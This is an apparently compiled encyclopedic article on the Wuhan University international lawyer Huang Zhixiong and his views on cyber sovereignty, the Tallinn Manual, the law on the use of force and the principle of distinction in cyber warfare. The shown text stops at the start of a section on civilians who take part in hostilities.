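# Huang Zhixiong on international law, cyber operations and autonomous weapons

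## Huang's career and the legal background

Huang Zhixiong (黄志雄) is a professor of international law at Wuhan University. He writes in Chinese and English on how international law governs what states do to one another through computer networks, from spying on a ministry to disabling a power grid in wartime. States still disagree on how far rules written for territory, troops and bombs apply to cyberspace, and on who should decide. Huang helped write the Tallinn Manual 2.0, the best-known restatement of the law on cyber operations, as part of a project hosted by a NATO-accredited centre. He is also one of the Manual's Chinese critics.

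Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, raise similar questions. Huang has no known publication devoted to them, so his likely views have to be inferred from his work on cyber operations.

### From trade law to cyberspace

Huang earned his bachelor's degree (1996), master's degree (1999) and doctorate (2002) at Wuhan University and has taught there since 2002, according to the university's *Huang ZhiXiong*, a staff profile from about 2016. He began as a trade lawyer. His doctoral thesis, published as a book in 2005, dealt with development issues in the World Trade Organization, and in 2004 he earned a second master's degree from the World Trade Institute in Bern. He was a Fulbright scholar at Harvard Law School in 2010–11.

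The earliest cyber article on the profile, from 2013, is about the London Process, a series of international conferences on cyberspace that Britain launched in 2011. Also in 2013, he co-edited a book on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties fight armed conflicts. In 2014 he examined how well existing attribution rules, which determine when a person's conduct counts as a state's, work for cyber operations. A 2015 article covered "cyber warfare" and China's strategies for dealing with it. This mixture of legal analysis and advice to his own country recurs in his career.

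The University of Aberdeen's *ACCPIL Seminar*, the notice for a talk he gave on the UN cybercrime convention of December 2024, lists his more recent titles as Hongyi Chair Professor, Vice Dean of the Law School and Director of the Institute for Cyber Governance. *Wuhan University expands legal education with dedicated international law school* (Liu and Liu, 2026) reports that Wuhan has since opened a separate School of International Law, on 27 June 2026, under another dean, Qin Tianbao. Huang's posts may have changed with it.

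### Expert and translator of the Tallinn Manual

The Tallinn Manual is a book of rules with commentary, in which independent experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. It is hosted by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Tallinn, Estonia. The first edition, published in 2013, covered cyber warfare. Version 2.0, published in February 2017, kept that material and added peacetime law, including state responsibility, human rights and the law of the sea. Michael Schmitt, an American international lawyer, directed both editions. A third edition is under way, with Marko Milanovic of the University of Reading as co-general editor, according to Xiamen Academy of International Law's *Prof. Marko MILANOVIC* (2026).

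The experts sat in a personal capacity. They adopted each rule by consensus as a statement of existing law and recorded their disagreements in the commentary, attributing views to "the majority" or "a few" of them without giving names. Before they finished version 2.0, the Dutch government brought together legal advisers from more than fifty states to comment on drafts. No state approved the Manual, and it is not legally binding. It is influential because legal advisers and policymakers around the world consult it, as the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) notes.

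Huang was the only Chinese expert among the twenty in the group for version 2.0, according to Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong Made a Trip to Estonia for Academic Exchange*. By taking part, he showed that he was willing to help restate existing law in a forum with NATO's name on it, while his government wanted states to make the rules at the United Nations. His membership does not show which rules he favoured, and because the commentary is anonymous, nobody can tell whether he was in the majority or the minority on any point. His signed writing is much better evidence of his views.

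He also voiced his doubts abroad. In May 2015, while the group was still working, he spoke at the centre's own conference in Estonia on the first Manual's treatment of *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may use force. He called the talk "Countering Cyber Warfare with a War on Cyber Warfare?"

University of Exeter's *Leading Chinese professor visits Exeter Law School* (2018) records that he had also completed a full Chinese translation of the 600-page volume by the time he visited in May 2018. Translating the book does not imply agreeing with it, and Chinese officials and scholars could use the text as a guide to the law or to what Western lawyers were likely to argue. Huang has helped them with both. On 30 March 2017, weeks after version 2.0 appeared, he briefed nearly thirty people from the international bureau of China's internet regulator for almost three hours. He covered the Manual's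 disputed points and what the English text of Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong made a special report for the International Cooperation Bureau* (2018) calls "coping strategies" for China.

Advising one's own government is common in this field. Schmitt, for example, held a chair at the US Naval War College while he directed the Tallinn project. Huang and Schmitt both took part "in a personal capacity", which meant that no government gave them instructions at the meetings, though they could still have national attachments.

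Huang also has academic ties to the West. He wrote with Kubo Mačák, then at Exeter, on the rule of law in cyberspace. On another trip to Britain he discussed sovereignty and non-intervention at Chatham House, the London think tank. Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong Visited the UK for Academic Exchanges* reports that he took questions on China's position after a lecture at Sheffield subtitled "Some Personal Reflections". Foreign audiences evidently look to him to explain Beijing's thinking even when he is giving his own views.

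### Rapporteur for Asian and African states

Huang's work for the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) ties him more closely to the Chinese government. AALCO, founded in 1956 after the Bandung Conference of Asian and African states, advises its 47 member governments on international law. It took up cyberspace in 2014 at China's initiative and created a working group the following year. In May 2016, on the Chinese government's recommendation, AALCO elected Huang as the group's special rapporteur, the expert who drafts its reports and proposed texts. Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong was elected as Special Rapporteur of international organizations* (2018) presents the post as a way to strengthen the voice of China and other Asian and African countries in rule-making, and says he has supplied the Chinese government with many consultation reports.

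Huang attended AALCO's 2017 session in Nairobi as both rapporteur and a member of the Chinese delegation, according to Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong attended the 56th annual meeting of the AALCO* (2018). It is hard to describe an office-holder as independent of a state while he sits in its delegation. This is the strongest evidence about his independence, and it comes from his own university, which had no reason to play down his standing abroad.

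Since 2019 Huang has led the drafting there of a declaration of principles on the international law applicable to cyberspace, which has to satisfy many governments besides China's. Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong Participates in the 61st Annual Conference* reports that China, South Korea, Japan and Vietnam were among the states that commented when he presented it in Bali in October 2023. The chair of the working group came from Iran's foreign ministry. In September 2024, after several revisions, he attached the declaration to a draft report for the group's meeting in Bangkok, according to Wuhan University's *Professors from Law School participated in the 62nd Annual Session*. Because both allies and adversaries of the United States have a say in the text, it is poor evidence of what Huang himself thinks, and not much better evidence of what China thinks.

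### Treaties, custom and sovereignty

International law comes mainly from treaties, which bind the states that consent to them, and custom, which binds states generally. Custom arises when states widely follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Very few treaties deal specifically with what states may do to each other by cyber means, so the argument is mostly about whether general treaties, above all the UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions, and the custom around them apply to conduct that the drafters never imagined.

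Official statements carry weight because they are evidence of what states believe the law requires. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, a piece for the UN's disarmament research institute, counted only 37 states with a published position on international law in cyberspace, fewer than one in five UN members. An expert manual can fill the gap left by the other governments, so it matters who the experts are.

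Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its own territory and its independence from other states. A related rule, non-intervention, forbids states from coercing one another in matters that each is free to decide for itself, such as its choice of government. Cyber sovereignty is the claim that a state's authority extends to the networks, data and online activity within its territory. Few governments deny that servers are located in some state's territory, but they disagree about the legal consequences. For example, if one country's intelligence service copies files from another country's ministry without damaging anything, the intrusion is unlawful under a strict view of sovereignty but unfriendly and legal under a looser one.

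Cyber sovereignty also concerns a government's control over what its own population reads and writes online. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) contrasts Russia and China, which use the idea to support strict national control, with the United States and the European Union, which favour an open global internet. A government can take a strict view of foreign intrusions without wanting a censored internet, so restricting foreign intrusions and controlling domestic content need separate arguments.

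### The two bodies of law on war

*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may resort to force. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states, except when the Security Council authorises it or a state defends itself against an armed attack. It is difficult to decide which cyber operations count as force. The Tallinn experts compared their scale and effects with those of conventional operations. By that test, a cyber operation that bursts a dam counts as force, as bombing the dam would, but one that wipes a bank's records is much harder to classify.

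IHL applies equally to both sides once an armed conflict exists, whoever started it. A state lawfully defending itself still may not shell a hospital, and a soldier in an aggressor's army does not commit a war crime by using lawful means to kill enemy combatants. The separation between IHL and the law on starting wars matters here because critics often object that discussing IHL in cyberspace makes cyber war seem acceptable. The usual reply is that IHL never grants permission to start a war, and that applying it to cyber war does not endorse cyber war, just as the Geneva Conventions are not an endorsement of invasion.

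The principle of distinction is central to IHL. It requires parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. These tests are hard to apply to computer networks, where the same cable can carry army orders and hospital records, and a civilian programmer may take part in a battle from another continent.

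### Where states negotiate

Most UN discussion of cyber operations between states has taken place in two kinds of body. The first, the Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), were small groups of government-nominated experts who worked by consensus. In their 2013 report, the experts accepted that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information technology. The 2015 report added eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. It also listed humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction as established legal principles but did not use the term "international humanitarian law" (IHL), which shows how sensitive the subject was. A later group failed to agree on a report in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about self-defence and IHL.

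The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), by contrast, was open to every UN member. It met under two successive mandates from 2019 to July 2025. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced it and held its first plenary in New York in July 2026. China's foreign ministry values both formats. In *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*, Wang (2026) credited the GGEs with the eleven norms and the OEWGs with winning wider agreement to them.

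Autonomous weapons have a separate forum in Geneva, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 framework treaty has protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts, which has no connection with the cyber groups of the same name. The CCW works by consensus, so in practice a single state can block a new protocol.

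### Three positions

Western governments and most of the Tallinn experts hold that existing law, including the right of self-defence and all of IHL, already covers cyber operations. They think the remaining task is to interpret that law, and they see little need for a new general treaty, which might weaken the existing rules. They disagree about sovereignty. Britain denies that it is a separate rule that a remote intrusion could break, while France and the Tallinn experts treat it as one.

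The Chinese government accepts that the UN Charter governs cyberspace, puts sovereignty first, and wants states to negotiate new rules at the United Nations. It has urged caution in applying *jus ad bellum* and IHL to cyberspace, for fear of turning it into a battlefield. Its newest statement, summarised in the Foreign Ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), adds a principle of "digital sovereignty", which includes each country's right to choose its own AI technologies. Thailand, an AALCO member, took a different position in July 2025. It affirmed both that sovereignty applies in full and that IHL covers cyber operations in armed conflict, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

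Huang shares his government's attachment to sovereignty and its wish for new rules. In May 2016 he was calling for a global cybercrime convention, according to Wuhan University's *Chinese Expert was Elected the Special Rapporteur of AALCO Cyberspace International Law*. He also accepts that existing law applies, including international humanitarian law, though he objects to parts of the Tallinn Manual's interpretation of it. At an International Committee of the Red Cross seminar, he proposed what Wuhan University called a "dynamic and evolutionary approach" to the existing rules on distinction. He is thus more willing than Chinese diplomats have usually been to work out in detail how the law of war would apply in a cyber conflict.

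## Existing law, sovereignty and new treaties for cyberspace

Huang made his fullest case against the Western reading of the law in *国际法在网络空间的适用* ("The Application of International Law in Cyberspace"), a 2016 article in the *Global Law Review*. He discloses in a footnote that he was still working on the second Tallinn Manual at the time.

### The 2016 article

Huang agrees with the West that existing international law applies to cyberspace. The internet carries information much as newspapers and television do, so he finds it hard to argue that the law protecting free expression does not apply online. Russia and Georgia attacked each other's networks during their 2008 war, and he sees no reason to exempt such attacks from IHL. He also welcomes the GGE's 2013 report. He disagrees over which rules governments emphasise and how they interpret them.

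Huang argues that Western governments talk mostly about human rights law and the law on the use of force. He cites the American cyberspace strategy of 2011, which put basic freedoms and self-defence among its founding principles, and a 2012 speech by Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, which dealt largely with the use of force. He thinks these governments choose this emphasis out of self-interest. Free-expression law gives them grounds to criticise how China and others run their networks, and self-defence gives the states with the strongest militaries a legal basis for military responses. Sovereignty, non-intervention and the ban on force, which he regards as the foundation of the UN Charter, get less attention than the exceptions to them, and he wants these principles to come first.

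Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, would accept some of this. In *Taming the Lawless Void*, Schmitt (2020) wrote that states advocate interpretations that advance their national interests, and that they read the rules to keep as many responses open as possible. This is also true of the Chinese government, which wants a free hand over its own networks and so benefits from putting sovereignty first. A self-interested reading can still be correct. But Huang overstates the neglect of sovereignty, which the first Tallinn Manual addresses in Rule 1.

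Huang also complains that Western lawyers stretch the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter. He says they would allow self-defence against any cyber attack that kills people or destroys property, and even against some that cause only non-physical losses. He says they would also allow force against non-state hackers and against attacks that have not happened yet. He is right that lawyers dispute the last two claims even for conventional weapons. He is less fair on non-physical losses, because the experts behind the first Manual disagreed about them and left the question open. Wang Meili and Chen Yu make much the same complaint about Western scholars in *论网络空间中的禁止使用武力原则*, a study of the ban on force in cyberspace.

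### Poisoned rivers and economic sanctions

The most original part of the article is its criticism of the "scale and effects" standard, which the Tallinn experts used to compare cyber operations with conventional ones. The phrase comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*.

Huang replies that the same harm can come from acts that nobody calls force. An upstream country might discharge toxic substances into a river, killing people and ruining forests and farmland in the country downstream, or one country's sanctions might cause famine and economic turmoil in another. The results resemble those of war, but states do not treat either act as an armed attack, and either may even be lawful. Harm on a certain scale is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an armed attack. He concludes that lawyers who apply the standard outside its military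 setting will get misleading answers.

The 1986 judgment partly supports him. The Court was considering armed bands sent across a border, and it used scale and effects to distinguish an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident". It was comparing acts of violence that were already military in kind, and did not say that any act becomes an armed attack if it causes enough harm.

The standard's defenders have a good answer on sanctions, partly from a 1999 article by Schmitt that Huang cites. Schmitt proposed considering not only the severity of the harm but also factors such as how quickly and directly it follows, how far the operation intrudes into the target state, and whether international law normally permits that kind of pressure. The first Manual used a similar list to help identify uses of force. Sanctions differ from force on nearly all of these factors. They cause hunger slowly and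 through many other people's decisions, and states are generally free to stop trading with one another. Malware that blows up a chemical plant, by contrast, does immediate damage on the victim's territory. The Charter's drafters also rejected a Brazilian proposal in 1945 to extend the ban on force to economic measures.

The river is a harder case because Huang doesn't say why the upstream state contaminated it. If a factory carelessly dumped waste, that is pollution. If the government released poison to kill people, many lawyers would call it a use of force, since the poison serves as a weapon. The Court said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapons a state uses. A hacker who opens a dam's gates to drown a town is much closer to that government than to the careless factory.

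Huang's logical point that harm alone cannot be the test still holds. But he never says what else is required. If it is the use of a military weapon, then either almost no cyber operation qualifies, however many people it kills, or lawyers have to decide when code is a weapon, probably by looking at its effects.

### Stuxnet and the double-standard charge

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility and came to light in 2010. American newspapers reported that the United States and Israel were behind it. Huang calls it the closest thing yet to real cyber war, and he accuses Washington of warning about other countries' cyber attacks while carrying out its own. He also says that Stuxnet plainly met the Tallinn Manual's criteria for an armed attack, but that the Manual "explicitly refused" to say so because doing so would have hurt the United States.

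Huang's own footnote undermines his charge against the Manual. In it he reports that, according to the commentary, no cyber attack had been internationally agreed to be an armed attack, though some of the experts thought Stuxnet had crossed the threshold. The group printed both views and failed to reach the consensus its rules required, which is different from refusing to make the finding. Huang gives no evidence that the experts who held back were protecting Washington, though they may have been. They also had a respectable legal reason available, since the Court treats only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks and damage to centrifuges may fall short of that.

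His argument about Stuxnet is also in some tension with his argument about rivers. If physical damage is not enough to make an armed attack, the wrecked centrifuges do not prove that Stuxnet was one. He can still say that the experts misapplied their own test, but he cannot assume that applying it correctly gives the right answer.

The accusation against the American government is stronger. Koh said in 2012 that cyber operations causing significant destruction would probably count as uses of force, and that states could potentially act in self-defence against any illegal use of force. By that reasoning, Iran could have claimed a right to respond to Stuxnet with force, a claim Washington would very likely have rejected.

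Huang makes a similar charge about spying. In 2014 American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing companies' secrets, a year after Edward Snowden had exposed the scale of American surveillance. Huang says American officials and think tanks justified treating the two kinds of spying differently by twisting trade agreements into a ban on "economic espionage" that did not cover other espionage. But in September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement was a political promise, so it does not refute Huang's reading of the law, but with it Beijing accepted in practice a distinction that he called hegemonic.

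### New rules by treaty or by custom

Huang thinks Western governments are making new rules for cyberspace through custom, even though they say none are needed. He sees both the 2014 indictment and the first Tallinn Manual as attempts to set precedents that other states might follow. Schmitt had described the manual's rules as customary law, but Huang finds too little state practice to support many of them, and he accuses the experts of stretching old custom to cover new facts to suit Western policy. Because no fixed number of states must take part for a custom to form, he fears that a few powerful states could declare a rule settled without the rest.

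Later research supports his doubts about practice. Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, examined eleven cyber incidents that followed the first Manual and found it unclear whether states were ready to accept its rules. Most governments had said nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), an American think tank, suggested that some were staying out of other countries' disputes and others lacked the lawyers to take part.

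Defenders of the Manuals can answer that both are only expert opinion, which is how *A reference for cyber operations*, The Cipher Brief's notice on the second Manual, describes them. They can add that many governments commented on the second in draft. In China, Wu Chu's newspaper commentary *网络空间国际法应由联合国来管* ("The UN should be in charge of international law for cyberspace") still dismissed the second Manual as the product of a small Western circle. Huang belonged to that circle, and his surviving criticism is mostly of the first Manual. In 2016 he noted that the second would shift attention from war to operations short of war and to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. He said only that the practical importance of this shift remained to be seen.

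Huang prefers treaties because they are written down, systematic and more certain. He lists three Western objections: treaties would be hard to enforce, they might strengthen authoritarian control of the internet, and existing law already suits the West. He responds that no arms-control treaty fits cyber weapons, and that European states wrote a special treaty on cybercrime in 2001 and have promoted it abroad ever since. The comparison with cybercrime is weaker than it looks, because the 2001 convention helps governments prosecute criminals, while the treaty that Western states resist would regulate governments themselves.

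A bigger difficulty is that the United States, whose conduct worries Huang most, could stay out of a treaty. Customary law can bind even a reluctant power, unless it objected persistently while the rule was forming. Huang seems aware of the problem, since his immediate proposals are modest. He recommends building on the voluntary code of conduct that China, Russia and four Central Asian states put before the UN. He also suggests a General Assembly declaration of principles and work by the UN's International Law Commission.

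### Cyber sovereignty

Near the end of the article, Huang admits that China had been promoting cyber sovereignty without a developed theory of it, and that its legal basis, content and criteria for application needed further study. The following year he edited a Chinese book on the subject, *网络主权论*. Wuhan University's *网络主权* (2021), known in English as *Sovereignty in Cyberspace: Theory and Practice*, is a paper from eight Chinese institutions. In September 2021 Huang appeared as convener of the expert group for its third version. The group had ten members, including Nicholas Tsagourias of the University of Sheffield. Because the paper is a collective text, no single sentence can safely be credited to Huang.

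The paper derives four rights of states from cyber sovereignty: to choose their own internet policies, to take part equally in making international rules, to exercise jurisdiction, and to defend their networks. States also have duties to stay out of other countries' systems and internal affairs, not to knowingly let their territory be used for harmful operations, and to protect users' lawful rights.

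On the main Western dispute, the group sides with France and Germany against Britain, calling sovereignty a binding "principle and rule". If sovereignty is a rule, the victim may be able to take countermeasures even against an intrusion that coerces nobody and damages nothing. If it is only a principle behind other rules, the victim has to show a breach of one of those, such as non-intervention. The British view gives intelligence agencies more room but victims fewer legal remedies. *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* (Lahmann, 2022) describes two challenges to an emerging consensus on the subject: "cyber imperialism" from the United States and its Five Eyes intelligence partners, and "cyber-Westphalia" from China, Russia and Iran. The Five Eyes are less united than this suggests, since the Chinese paper quotes New Zealand, a member, as accepting territorial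 sovereignty as a rule in its own right.

Those who agree that sovereignty is a rule disagree about what violates it. The Chinese paper treats any unauthorised penetration of another state's systems as a violation, which would make nearly all cyber espionage illegal, including China's. France's position is close to this. Most of the Tallinn experts required some harmful effect, as does Norway. The fourth version of the paper, from 2023, quotes Norway as mentioning physical damage, loss of function, and interference with government functions. It cites such statements as support, but they support the claim that sovereignty is a rule much better than they support the paper's low threshold for a violation.

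The text is close to government policy. In December 2021, three months after the third version came out, the foreign ministry published its own paper on sovereignty. It describes violations in almost the same words, as shown by the English extracts in *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* from CCDCOE, the Tallinn centre that hosts the Manual. The Chinese text, *中方关于网络主权的立场*, gives the same four rights in the same order. It is unknown whether the ministry borrowed from Huang's group or both worked from a common draft. But the English extracts call sovereignty a "legally binding principle" and omit the word "rule", although the fourth version of the experts' paper quotes the government as using both terms.

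Critics object that the concept gives legal cover to censorship, and China does run the world's best-known system for blocking foreign websites. The paper's own terms support this objection. They let a state "manage and guide" the spread of information at home and stop foreign organisations from distorting facts or spreading content that threatens public order, with no independent check on what counts as distortion. They include a duty to promote openness, but protect only users' "lawful" rights, which domestic law defines.

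Huang could fairly answer that every state regulates online content, and that sovereignty has never excused a breach of human rights law. He accepts that this law applies online, but in his 2016 article he does not explain when a restriction on speech goes too far. He treats the subject almost entirely as a weapon that Western states use against others.

### The article with Kubo Mačák

A year later, in the milder *Towards the International Rule of Law in Cyberspace*, Huang and Mačák (2017) compared Chinese and Western approaches to five subjects: how to identify and develop international law, who should govern the internet, how sovereignty applies, whether cyberspace is being militarised, and whether cyber espionage is legal. They concluded that it is "inaccurate" to see China and the West as sharply divided camps. They found overlapping views and an overall movement towards convergence,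 "even if modest in scope and velocity".

In 2016 Huang had written of "two opposing camps", one led by the United States and the other represented by China and Russia. That article also has a passage on convergence, where he observes that every major power needs rules for a network they all depend on and praises the GGE's 2015 report as important progress. But he thought that division was still the dominant trend and that convergence had barely begun. The change in tone may owe something to his co-author, and something to the readership, since the 2016 article ends with advice on how China can gain influence over the rules. Official funding does not explain the change, because Chinese state research money supported the milder, later article too.

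Exeter's repository received the accepted manuscript in May 2017, and the journal published it on 3 July. Unluckily for the paper, that year's GGE broke up in between without a report. Cuba objected publicly that the draft report would legitimise unilateral force and turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations, and Huang had made a similar argument in 2016.

### The UN talks since 2017

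Later events support the convergence thesis more on sovereignty than on any other issue. Germany, Norway and Italy have said that sovereignty is a rule, and China has joined them, at least in substance. The United States and Britain have not moved nearly as far. "The West" was probably too broad a category for the comparison, since China is closer to Germany on this question than Britain is.

China and the West still differ on espionage. In its 2021 paper, China condemns unauthorised penetration as such, while most Western governments avoid saying that spying breaks international law. Brazil, which belongs to neither camp, has called the interception of telecommunications a violation of sovereignty.

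The two sides have not come closer on militarisation either. In 2021 China was still urging "prudence" in applying the law of war to cyberspace, and its tone has since become more pessimistic. In *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN in July that the taboo on cyber warfare "has been openly broken" and that artificial intelligence is lowering the threshold for attacks between countries.

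States have agreed most readily on procedure. In July 2025, after six GGEs and two OEWGs, they agreed by consensus to set up the Global Mechanism, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* recounts. They also confirmed that international law applies and promised to keep discussing how, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. They had already agreed in 2013 that it applies. The new body works in five-year cycles, each ending in a review conference, according to the human rights group Global Partners Digital (2026). It has two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states build their capacities, but none devoted to international law. The UN's disarmament office has scheduled the groups' first meetings for 7–11 December 2026.

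The old argument about who should govern the internet continues in this forum. At the July 2026 plenary, states disagreed over objections to accrediting non-governmental organisations, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Some thought the objections shut out useful expertise, and others said they kept politics out of the talks.

States have made very little progress on new treaties. In its October 2021 paper, China asked for "new international legal instruments" designed for cyberspace and suggested cyber terrorism as a subject. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for binding agreements again in July 2026. The European Union wants to apply the existing law and carry out the voluntary norms instead. According to EU Cyber Direct, China has also told other states to seek a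 "universally-accepted consensus" rather than interpret the law regionally or in small groups. That position is in tension with Huang's AALCO declaration, a regional interpretation of the law that grew out of a Chinese initiative.

The UN has produced one treaty of the kind Huang wanted. In 2016 he described China and Russia pushing for a UN cybercrime convention while Western states tried to make the European convention global. The General Assembly adopted the UN convention in December 2024, and states signed it in Hanoi in 2025. Sukumar and Basu (2024), in *Back to the territorial state*, see the negotiations as a way China and Russia challenged the liberal order online. Huang was right that a universal treaty was possible despite Western reluctance. But this one deals with crime, where governments have a common enemy, and it has still started slowly. In January 2026 states could not agree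 on rules of procedure for its conference of parties, mainly because they disputed the role of non-governmental groups. In November Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, called its implementation unsettled. A treaty limiting what the same governments may do to each other would be much harder to negotiate.

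## Who and what may be attacked in cyber warfare

Until states agree on such a treaty, IHL is the main legal limit on what armies and hackers may do to computer networks in wartime. Huang wants China to explain how it reads that law, which its government has mostly avoided doing.

### China's case for caution

Wang Lei, the head of China's delegation, gave China's reasons at the OEWG's first formal session in 2019. He asked other states to handle the law of armed conflict with "uttermost prudence", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Intervention by Counselor Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation* (2019). He said some states already treated cyberspace as a battlefield and were developing weapons for it. He argued that confirming that the laws of war apply there would give those states rules of engagement and amount to "a legal certificate for cyber wars".

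Wang also asked how anyone could comply with distinction in practice when soldiers and civilians both take part in cyber conflicts, attackers are hard to trace, and the damage is hard to see or contain. That October, at AALCO's annual session in Dar es Salaam, the Chinese delegate added that developing countries would be at a disadvantage in making the rules because they lag behind in technology, and that the rules might be unfair to them as a result.

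The usual reply to the first argument is that affirming the rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) does not legitimise a conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives this reply in its Chinese-language paper on when IHL applies to information technology. China accepted much the same idea in 1983, when it joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on distinction. Under its preamble, nothing in the Protocol legitimises aggression.

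Wang's practical doubts don't show that the law doesn't apply either. If malware spreads uncontrollably from an army's computers to civilian ones, the principle of distinction already forbids using it, just as it forbids a bomb that can't be aimed.

The fairness argument is better, because the states that develop cyber doctrine first have the most influence on how others interpret the law. But a government that stays out of the discussion gives those states even more influence, and many developing countries want to take part. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, a chapter on the second OEWG, list Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Jordan and Senegal among 17 states that made a joint statement on IHL. Cuba, Russia and Nicaragua were among the cautious states. The African Union said in 2024 that IHL applies to cyber operations in armed conflict.

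### Huang and Ying's answer

Huang responded to his government in 2021 with *The application of the principle of distinction in the cyber context*, an article for the *International Review of the Red Cross* written with Yaohui Ying, then his doctoral student. Huang and Ying (2021) see "no legal obstacle" to applying IHL to cyberspace. They find official caution partly understandable, because there is little state practice to go on. But they also suggest that it may be "a delaying tactic" while China works out a plan, and they expect that China will have to take a position, willingly or not.

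This is blunt language for someone who has sat in a Chinese delegation. It was not only for foreign readers, since Ying's Chinese translation keeps the remark about delay, though it changes the government's "negative attitude" to a "conservative" one.

Huang had been more hesitant in 2016. In an article that year he saw no reason to exempt cyber attacks from IHL, but a few pages later he wrote that most of them can hardly distinguish military from civilian targets, so it was still unclear whether and how existing IHL could apply to them. He also said that Western talk about the laws of war was helping to militarise cyberspace, an argument close to Wang's. By 2021 he no longer asked whether IHL could apply. He still worried about militarisation, but now treated it as a reason to read the rules on targeting narrowly.

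China has also moved, though not as far, and none of the steps described here establishes whom a Chinese cyber unit may attack. Huang and Ying describe the 2015 GGE report's guarded wording, which lists distinction "where applicable", as a compromise with states, presumably including China, that did not want to mention IHL by name. In May 2021 a later GGE, which had a Chinese member, did mention IHL by name. Gronke and Steinbrecher recount that this group noted that IHL applies only in armed conflict and asked for more study of how and when its principles apply. In 2024 China and five other states launched a global initiative on IHL with the ICRC, part of which deals with information technology in war.

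### Who counts as a combatant

Suppose two countries are at war, and volunteers in one of them attack servers that the other's army uses to schedule fuel deliveries. One volunteer writes the code, another runs it, and a third gives the order. Something like this happened in February 2022, when a Ukrainian minister called on volunteers to join an "IT Army" against Russia.

The volunteers' position depends first on whether they are combatants. The enemy may attack combatants at any time, even when they are not fighting, but it may not prosecute them for lawful acts of war and must treat them as prisoners of war if it captures them. It may prosecute civilians for the same acts.

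Under the Third Geneva Convention, a militia or volunteer group must meet five conditions for its members to be lawful combatants:

- it has a commander who is responsible for his subordinates
- its members wear a fixed distinctive sign that is recognisable at a distance
- they carry their arms openly
- they follow the laws of war
- the group belongs to a party to the conflict.

Huang and Ying think the conditions also apply implicitly to regular soldiers. They call organisation, compliance and belonging to a party "substantive" conditions, and regard wearing a distinctive sign and carrying arms openly as formalities that probably don't need considering in cyber warfare.

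Their reasons are practical. A defender who sees only network traffic cannot see the attacker's uniform, and nobody can carry malware openly. Some scholars have suggested marking military computers instead, as armies mark their vehicles and ships. Huang and Ying reject this because search programs could find the marked machines within minutes, and every system connected to them would become a target.

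The volunteers would probably not meet the requirement of organisation. Members of patriotic hacking groups often don't know one another, and they can ignore an order or leave without penalty. Whether they belong to a party is harder to judge, because the law is unsettled on how closely a state must control an online group. Huang and Ying doubt that the state must control each operation, since the condition applies to the group and not to its individual acts.

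The Tallinn experts agreed that the rule on carrying arms openly has little application in cyber operations. They kept the requirement to wear a distinctive sign, though some would excuse fighters from it where this puts no civilians at extra risk. Additional Protocol I is stricter than Huang and Ying's position. It lets fighters who cannot distinguish themselves keep combatant status, but only if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, combatants who fail to distinguish themselves during an attack likewise have no right to prisoner-of-war status.

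Dropping the signs could endanger civilians when the enemy responds to a cyber attack with a missile or a raid. Huang and Ying acknowledge this risk but say little about it. A military hacking unit might work in ordinary clothes on one floor of an office building. Soldiers who stormed the building could not tell the hackers from the civilians who work there, and the legal rule that a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt is hard to follow in a gunfight. Uniforms would help the soldiers distinguish them, even though they are useless online.

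Soldiers are lawful targets whatever they wear. If they hide among civilians, they risk losing their treatment as prisoners of war, so removing the sign requirement would give them less reason to stand apart. That would benefit the fighters but put the people around them in more danger. A narrower exception would excuse the sign online but require it wherever the enemy might meet the unit in person. In their conclusion, Huang and Ying say that cyber combatants must still distinguish themselves from civilians, but they don't explain how.

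### Civilians who take part

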